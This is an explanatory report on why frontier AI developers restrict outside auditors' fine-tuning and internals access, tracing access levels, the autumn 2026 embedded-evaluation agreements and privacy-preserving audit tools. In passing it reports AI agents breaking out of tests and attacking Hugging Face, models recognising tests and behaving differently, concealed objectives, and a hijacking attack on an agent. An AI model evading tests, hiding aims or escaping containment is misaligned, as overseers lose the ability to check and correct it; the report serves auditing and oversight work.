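# Why frontier AI developers resist giving auditors fine-tuning and internals access

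## What auditors ask for and how to test a refusal

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They let outside auditors test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, and sometimes afterwards. Some auditors are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are private or non-profit, such as METR, which measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers never intended.

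Auditors usually send a model text through an interface and read its replies, but many also want to retrain the model themselves and read the numbers inside it while it runs. Developers have mostly refused this access or granted it gradually. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access its own risk staff have, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors the following month. Both arrangements had limits, so developers' reasons for withholding fuller access still matter.

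### Inside a very small model

Take an invented model, small enough to follow by hand. A user types "How do I open this lock without a key?" and the model has to pick the first word of its reply from two candidates, "Sorry" and "First". (A real model picks from many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks again for every token of the answer.)

The model turns the question into numbers. Suppose one of them is high whenever a request involves break-ins, and for this question it is 2.0. This number is an activation, an intermediate result that exists only while the model processes the question. The model then multiplies it by two stored numbers called weights, 2.5 for "Sorry" and 1.0 for "First". Training set the weights, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Anyone with a copy of all the weights and the architecture (the plan for combining them) can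 run the model themselves and alter it however they like.

The products, 5.0 and 2.0, are the logits, or scores, of the candidate tokens. A standard formula turns them into probabilities. The probability of "Sorry" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), or about 95%, which leaves about 5% for "First".

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Someone supplies a few hundred questions about locks with answers that begin "First", and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. The direction of each adjustment comes from a gradient, which measures how much a result changes when one number changes slightly. Here, adding 0.1 to the weight of 2.5 adds 0.2 to the logit for "Sorry". If fine-tuning lowers this weight to 0.5, the logits become 1.0 for "Sorry" and 2.0 for "First", and the model opens with "First" about 73% of the time. The auditor can then see whether the rest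 of the answer is a competent lesson in lock-picking or nonsense, which the earlier refusals didn't show.

### From black box to white box

AI auditors borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing, where they describe how much of a program the tester can see. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. If the auditor asks the lock question once, the toy model will most likely answer "Sorry", so the auditor would have to repeat it many times to estimate how often the model answers "First". Grey-box access adds some internal signals. If the developer returns the logits, the auditor can calculate the 5% chance of "First" from a single query. White-box access lets the auditor read and change the model's internals. The auditor could set the activation of 2.0 to zero, which makes both logits zero, and the model would then begin with "First" half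 the time. That would be fairly good evidence that this one activation drives the refusals.

Writers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on this ladder. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts training on the auditor's own examples as grey-box access, but choosing the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, with training data, source code and company documents. A developer can therefore truthfully report "grey-box access" with or without fine-tuning, and a reader has to ask which. The term "deep access" avoids this problem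 because it covers fine-tuning, white-box access, or both.

Deep access is also different from working inside a developer's offices. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal, calls for auditors with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Much of that is outside-the-box access, and an auditor could have a lot of it without reading a model's activations.

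In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at a common scale, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They defined three Access Levels, each including the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
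| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; a version without harmlessness training; reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, and the filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
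| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and full access to the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, releases that hang on the result, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it |

They matched AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The matching is their own reading of a text they admit is open to interpretation, and they worked only from what developers had made public. Their general list of grey-box methods includes reading some activations, but AL2 leaves that out, so in practice an auditor who wants activations is asking for AL3. They judged AL2 "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". For AL3, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, one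 whose weights the developer keeps private.

### Receiving the weights and operating on them

A developer can give an auditor white-box access in two ways. It can hand over the weights and rely on the auditor's promise not to misuse them. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers while the auditor sends instructions (train on these examples, return this activation, set that one to zero) and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues named the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of techniques, it allowed everything that full white-box access allowed except copying the weights. Auditors could still run gradient-based attacks, tamper with activations, study the model's inner mechanisms, and fine-tune it.

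Most of the dispute depends on the difference between giving auditors a model's weights and letting them work on the weights in place. Reasons for refusing the first do not necessarily apply to the second, which is harder to object to. Casper and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through a public service without receiving the model. They also suggested secure rooms at the developer's offices, modeled on nuclear inspections, and confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. Later proposals add trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator.

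Auditors can still learn secrets about a model without receiving its weights. In the toy model, an auditor who can read both the activation (2.0) and the logit (5.0) can divide the logit by the activation to recover the weight. This is harder in a real model, but still a concern. Casper and colleagues conceded that although a developer could safely share a small subset of weights, sharing products of weights and activations might allow an auditor to reconstruct the rest. They proposed a process in which developers could object to particular requests and someone would adjudicate. Charnock and colleagues noted that even token probabilities, a low level of access, can reveal a model's internal dimensions. Letting auditors work on a model in place is therefore safer than giving them a copy, but how much safer depends on what the system returns and how often.

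### What deep access is for

One purpose of deeper access is elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse may still have the ability, as in the lock example, and fine-tuning is a direct way to find out. Auditors also look for concealed objectives. Safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad aim without removing its internal representation, so auditors may find the aim in the activations even when it doesn't appear in the text. The most recent worry is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them than they would in use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites a comparison that Anthropic's staff could make because they had access to the internals of their model Mythos Preview. The model's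 written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read the activations found signs of such awareness 6.5% of the time.

Apollo Research says auditors should get, at minimum, raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. If a developer intervenes on a model's internals to reduce its awareness of being tested, Apollo wants auditors to have an equivalent control. It also wants them to have whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that auditors do not need it. Apollo tests models for a living, so it has an interest in better access, but its demand for parity is still useful because it covers only what the developer has already built for itself.

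### The case as it stood in 2024

Casper and colleagues, a large group from MIT, Harvard, Apollo Research and elsewhere, made the first full argument for deep access in January 2024. Until then, as far as the public knew, every outside auditor of a leading closed model had only black-box access, apart from some limited documentation.

Their central point was that an auditor who finds a bad output has shown that a failure exists, but finding none shows very little, since no finite set of questions covers all possible inputs. Access to the internals gives another kind of evidence. Their example was sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. Questions can turn up cases of a model flattering conservatives or liberals, but they cannot show that it never will. If a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably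 lacks the information it would need to pander. They added that white-box methods find inputs that break a model more efficiently than blind search, and that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety training seemed to have removed.

Some of this was weaker than it looked, because white-box attacks had their clearest successes on image models, where an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly. Text comes in discrete tokens, and the paper granted that several black-box attacks on language models were competitive. It also described methods for reading internals as imperfect. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued for black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that it carries fewer risks and its results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. It did not settle when an auditor needs more access. The claim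 about faithfulness now looks weaker. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the GPT-5.5 samples from a test for deliberate underperformance. The model still answered correctly, so there is no evidence that it cheated, but an auditor can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

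Casper and colleagues also guessed at why developers refuse. One reason was fear of leaks, which they thought developers could manage. The other was fear that an audit would expose poor performance or poor risk management, and so harm the developer's reputation or create legal liability. They offered no testimony from inside a company for either motive. A motive can be plausible without being documented, which is a reason to ask the same three questions about each explanation.

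### Three questions for any reason

*Has a developer stated it, or do outsiders infer it?* OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company fine-tuned its gpt-oss model for harmful abilities itself, and asked outsiders only to review the method, because the work was resource-intensive and needed infrastructure that few others have. OpenAI was releasing that model's weights anyway, so secrecy about them can hardly have been the obstacle, which makes the explanation easier to believe. Other statements are too broad to test. Apollo's 2026 agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and "security risks" could refer to handing over weights, operating on them, or something else. *Developing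 a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project Google supported, gives a second-hand account. It reports, after workshops that included people from the laboratories, that developers restrict access out of security concerns. Because a stated reason may be a pretext, and a company that feared embarrassment would be unlikely to announce it, the answer to this question establishes only what kind of evidence there is.

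*Does the developer's conduct towards customers, staff and governments fit its reason for refusing?* If fine-tuning is too dangerous to allow, it is odd to sell it, as OpenAI has for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Auditors might carry know-how to a rival, but so might employees, whom rivals actively recruit, and Casper and colleagues thought employees the greater risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their safety filters, including known vulnerabilities. This suggests that for some secrets, the recipient's identity matters more than the secret. These comparisons need care, because customers, for example, fine-tune released models behind safety filters, whereas an auditor would fine-tune an unreleased model without filters. Sometimes the conduct fits well. NDTV reports that when Anthropic gave METR access,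 it kept the model's architecture off limits, as one would expect of a company worried about trade secrets.

One way to test a refusal is to ask whether the developer's reasons would remain if nothing confidential could leave its systems. In this thought experiment, which does not depend on whether today's tools are good enough, an auditor can run any test on the model but take away only the conclusion. Fear of stolen weights should then disappear. The demand on engineers' time would remain, and might grow, since someone has to build and run the system. Fear of a bad result would also remain, because the auditor would still learn the result. The system would have to protect the auditor too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors have their own secrets, such as test questions that lose their value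 once a developer has seen them.

Apollo Research has proposed that an outsider review sensitive internals and report only whether the developer's claim holds, which works when the answer is a plain yes or no. But a person familiar with the 2026 negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky a model is. In such a case, the auditor cannot explain the risk without revealing some of that information, no matter how secure the machine used for the test.

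## What developers have granted and withheld since 2023

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. As of spring 2024, it seemed to have had no special access to any model since. The only other recent case publicly known by then of a developer sharing an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator was Google DeepMind giving the UK AI Safety Institute a little access to Gemini.

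Google also used a small set of outside testing groups and published the terms. According to its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the groups had access to a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks, through a chat window and an API. They designed their own tests and reported regularly to Google's teams. Google paid them for their time and let them turn the safety filters down or off. It called this black-box access, so the testers couldn't fine-tune the model or read its internals.

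A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or replies, so switching it off doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model's weights. In the toy model, a tester would still get "Sorry" about 95% of the time with the filters off. To find out how the model would answer if it didn't refuse, the tester has to find a prompt that gets past the refusal, fine-tune the model, or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse.

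Developers had more to report on red-teaming, in which people with specialist knowledge typically spend about ten hours each trying to provoke bad behaviour. Specialist evaluators had spent about 10,000 hours building their test suites but had few unreleased models to run them on. Developers' promises were also weak, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

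By 2025, outside testing before release was much more common, at least at OpenAI. The company listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers in its answers to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Those who assessed its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Tests of GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. More auditors were testing models earlier and for more things, but they were still mostly prompting the models and reading their outputs.

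### Exceptions for governments and one researcher

Government institutes got more access than private auditors. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes, internal policy documents, and modified versions of its models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute could also read the intermediate reasoning of the models OpenAI used as monitors. The two sides met weekly, and the institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

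A modified version of the model is a partial substitute for fine-tuning access. The developer retrains the model not to refuse requests, then lets the auditor test what it does. The auditor still has to trust that the developer removed the refusals thoroughly and didn't damage the model's underlying ability. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check both.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), this access helped CAISI understand how the system's parts fitted together. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. TMCnet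 reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The arrangement was voluntary and OpenAI publicised it, which suggests that developers do not always fear outside findings. It probably helped that OpenAI could fix these flaws quickly, since a finding that the model itself was untrustworthy would have been harder to deal with.

Anthropic made a different kind of exception by giving one researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, employee-level access to its models. The company had chosen to trust this person, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have given an auditor it hadn't picked. But it shows that Anthropic could give an outsider such access well before anyone pledged to do so.

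### Fine-tuning as a product

Developers were already selling fine-tuning to customers while auditors were asking for it. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and GPT-4o a year later. Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service in 2024. Customers upload examples, the provider trains the model on its servers, and customers can then query their private version. At least one auditor, Apollo Research, red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning interface before the company released it.

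These services are the "de facto" arrangement that Casper and colleagues described, at least for simple training on examples. Because they exist, it is hard to argue that in-place fine-tuning is technically infeasible.

How far commercial fine-tuning undermines a developer's refusal to give auditors the same access depends on which models customers can fine-tune. Haiku was the smallest model in its family. A company that sells fine-tuning for a small model but not for its best one is being consistent if it also keeps auditors from fine-tuning the best one. GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with a refusal, because it was OpenAI's flagship when the company began selling fine-tuning for it. These examples are from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show that customers can fine-tune the flagships of late 2026. Customers also got access only after a model's release, whereas auditors usually want it earlier,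 when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

### The pledges of September 2026

The autumn's changes followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke out of tests. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had already let in one researcher each from METR and Redwood, who tested its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that "never left the premises". It received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

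On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the head of Microsoft, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

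Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's job is to test and red-team models, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised it access "comparable to an employee's" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), including the chance to watch models in training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic was still working out many of the details and noted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

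The choice of Accenture also drew criticism because of its commercial ties to Anthropic. The two companies had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, and Anthropic was going to pay for the evaluation directly. On the day the evaluation was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators that were "meaningfully independent". One of their conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic agreed that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also said that the partnership was not exclusive and other evaluators would follow, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

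On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to using independent outside auditors. The accord is less specific than Altman's promise, because a company can have its safety controls independently assessed without giving the auditors an employee's view of its systems.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

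In mid-October, METR published its own description of the access evaluators should have. Mother Jones reported that, for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, METR also wanted private interviews with staff and openness about any limits on access.

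The next day, Anthropic announced terms that met much of this. The six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). This is a much looser rule than a list of approved interviewees. The exceptions are customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege, and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

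Anthropic said it held back the architecture because it feared leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*. It added that it would generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it. Binding agreements cover the six METR employees, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the same material.

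METR has the highest of three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's partnership is among these, so a month after Anthropic had promised Faculty access comparable to an employee's, only METR had such access.

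### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The offer covered checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, and OpenAI gave each assessor what it thought the evaluation needed. The table compares the published terms with Anthropic's.

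| Agreement | Team and length | What the auditor may see | Limits and stated grounds | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Customer data; legal privilege; architecture, for fear of leaks | Staff may share freely outside the closed categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Relevant code and data; training records with reasoning traces and rewards; queries to checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods only; technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
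| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's interpretability platform | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | That run only, within agreed "safety arrangements" | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models; tests of alignment after training, with results; safety documents | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |

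Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its team is to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. This is a real concession, but it is hard for an outsider to enforce, because if OpenAI withholds a log on security grounds, Apollo can't readily tell whether the log was also unfavourable.

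The rules tightly restrict conversations between Apollo's assessors and OpenAI employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after establishing it independently or getting a formal company statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but they also mean that an employee with a serious worry can discuss it with Apollo only if they are on a list OpenAI controls or OpenAI has been informed.

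METR has more freedom to choose its methods than to set the scope of its work. Within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), it chooses what to look for and how to test it. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. The scope of a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

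Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to white-box access, and Goodfire is also the assessor whose work most directly helps OpenAI build the model. Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to analyse the model's internals, watch training runs and track down unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, compared the arrangement to contract work and relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

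Apollo and Goodfire receive payment, while METR and Transluce do not but may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI also promised that the committee overseeing safety for its foundation's board would see the full reports and could speak to the assessors directly. Assessors could therefore report an unwelcome finding to the committee without going through the managers responsible for the model, even if the public never sees the evidence.

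### The quarrel over "employee-like"

OpenAI defended the limits by saying that nobody had yet standardised embedded assessments. It said it had drawn up its protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

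The critics complained that Altman had promised something else, though they did not dispute that some of the material was sensitive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems they hadn't thought to ask about. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, distinguished an auditor with an employee's access from one "hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman had made a public commitment.

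All three former employees may have grievances, and Mother Jones, which was especially harsh about the programme, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the published terms support the charge on their own. Evaluators leave after six weeks and need the company's permission to talk to staff, neither of which is usually true of employees. thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had given that check as one of the purposes of embedding evaluators.

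Apollo itself wants more access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires an employee's level of access, with enough data and records to reach the truth even if a developer were trying to hide it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also tests AI systems, gave an example of why the records matter. If a model does well in a test of whether it will let people shut it down, an outsider without the training data can't tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that very test. Apollo nevertheless called the pilot an ambitious first step, and Nathan Calvin, who criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, thought the four collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI builds on them.

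### No stated right to fine-tune

None of the published terms gives an auditor the right to fine-tune a model, although Apollo had listed fine-tuning among its minimum requirements earlier in the year. OpenAI's agreements cover querying checkpoints, reading records and running independent tests. Some of the wording could be read to include fine-tuning, since METR is allowed to carry out "elicitation experiments", and Apollo and Transluce are to have the tools and computing power they need for independent testing. At Anthropic, METR might be able to fine-tune models if the risk staff whose access it shares can do so.

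The new access is uneven on Charnock and colleagues' scale. The early checkpoints and reasoning traces that Apollo will get belong to AL1, the lowest level of access to the model. Token probabilities and fine-tuning would raise it to AL2, and activations to AL3, but Apollo's published terms mention none of these. Apollo is far above the lowest level for information about the model, with access to training code, datasets and the rewards given during training. In autumn 2026, developers gave much more access to their records than to their models, with Goodfire as the main exception.

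### Why access widened when it did

None of these agreements relied on new cryptography. OpenAI used escorts and company devices that stayed in the building. Anthropic used office space, contracts and an information barrier between the six METR employees and their colleagues. Casper and colleagues had suggested secure rooms and confidentiality rules in January 2024, so developers could have adopted most of these measures much earlier. A lack of secure technology can't have been the decisive obstacle to granting access to code, training records and supervised conversations.

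Refusing had become harder by the autumn of 2026. The summer's incidents had made outside scrutiny a public issue, Amodei's pledge put pressure on his competitors, and the accord gave companies a commitment to cite. OpenAI cited it when it announced its assessors. In the same week, according to ITPro, California sued the company, alleging a "loss of control" over its systems in 80 incidents. A company under such pressure may let auditors in without dropping any of its objections, so the timing is poor evidence that the objections were insincere, though it does suggest they were never absolute.

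Requiring a device to stay on the premises is a sensible precaution against theft, so developers' fear of theft may have been genuine but easier to manage than they had implied. A list of approved interviewees does much less to prevent theft. It mainly controls what the assessors hear, and it isn't clear from the published terms whether the aim is to protect trade secrets or to keep bad news from getting out.

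METR's two agreements are useful to compare because they involve the same auditor and were made a month apart. At Anthropic, METR has colleagues who can speak freely about almost anything except customers, legal advice and architecture, while at OpenAI it has access to one training run. Both companies have valuable models to protect and could use the same security methods. OpenAI had a harder summer and faced a state lawsuit, which may have made its lawyers more cautious, and it was running four assessments at once. Even so, much of the difference in access probably comes from what each company was willing to let an outsider learn. Neither company has publicly offered fine-tuning, so the autumn agreements don't show whether the same pressure would overcome the fear of creating a dangerous version of a model.

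## Tools that let auditors work on a model without receiving it

The agreements of autumn 2026 relied on escorts, contracts and company laptops. These measures protect a developer's secrets only to the extent that the auditor keeps its promises. They also do little to protect the auditor's test questions, which the developer may use, even accidentally, to train its next model.

Engineers have proposed several tools for auditing a model without receiving a copy of it. Research interfaces and supervised rooms are forms of access control, because the developer decides what the auditor may do and can watch the work. Trusted execution environments and computation on encrypted or secret-shared data are privacy-preserving infrastructure in the strict sense, because they can hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Zero-knowledge proofs on their own hide the weights but usually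 not the tests, because a developer normally has to see a test to prove anything about the model's answer to it.

| Tool | What goes in | Computation | What comes out | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The auditor's instructions and data | Approved fine-tuning, queries, or reading and changing of activations | Whatever the developer's rules allow | The developer, to run the job honestly and not keep the tests |
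| Supervised room | The auditor, in person | Whatever the developer permits on its own machines | Reviewed notes, plus what the auditor remembers | The auditor, to be discreet; the developer, to show the real model |
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted weights, training data and tests | A program both sides have approved | A result agreed in advance | The chip makers, the approved program, and whoever verifies the attestation |
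| Encrypted or secret-shared computation | Scrambled data, or random-looking shares of it | Arithmetic on the scrambled data | A result only the intended recipient can read | The mathematics; with shares, the servers' promise not to pool them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, a public fingerprint of them, and a test | The model's answer and a proof | The answer and the proof | The mathematics, and that the fingerprint belongs to the right model |

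### Research interfaces and supervised rooms

A research interface accepts instructions for an experiment and runs them on the servers that host the model. Bucknall and Trager called for such interfaces in 2023, under the name "structured access". The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American academic service, has built one for models whose weights are already public. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A researcher writes code that names a place in the model and something to do there, such as reading or replacing an activation. NDIF's servers carry out these instructions while the model runs and return only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, the researcher sets three activations in a small Llama model to 10 while it completes the phrase "The truth is the". With this change, the model may produce "lie" where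 it would have produced "truth".

The interface can also compute gradients, change a copy of the weights and run training loops, so it could support most of the model access in AL3. NDIF has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. It hosts no closed models, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design and still keep their weights secret. They also mention that Anthropic had a similar internal system, Garçon, by 2021. It let Anthropic's researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code its users wrote, which is reasonable for colleagues but would let a dishonest outsider copy the weights. An interface for auditors would need tighter limits, but at least one frontier developer had built much of the necessary software for its own staff years before the current dispute.

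The developer can read every instruction that reaches a research interface, including the auditor's test questions. The auditor has no technical proof that the answers came from the right model. The auditor also has to specify which layer each request concerns, and so has to know something about the model's layout, which some developers would rather not disclose.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying confidential data, has used a more cautious version of the same idea. According to Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, a researcher proposes a question and the code to answer it, the owner of the data or model approves and runs the code, and the researcher receives only the answer. In 2023, the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers use this process to test whether its recommendation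 algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The researchers developed their code on mock data, Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data, and they found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify such videos. The process hid Dailymotion's data from the researchers, which is why Beers and Toner present it as a privacy-enhancing technology, but strictly speaking it was closer to access control because Dailymotion could see exactly what the researchers were asking.

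Letting auditors work in a supervised room requires no special software. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including document review rooms, escorts, logs of everything a visitor opens, and accounts that expire automatically. They also suggest keeping visitors' devices off the wireless network. OpenAI used a version of this approach in the summer of 2026, with escorts and on-site devices. Such a room can prevent someone from taking a terabyte of weights, but visitors can still remember how the model works. It is also slow to set up, and Beers and Toner complain that arrangements involving secure facilities and lengthy legal agreements are hard to scale.

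### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, protects data from the people who run the computer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and vouches for a public key that matches them. When someone starts the environment, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the environment stops.

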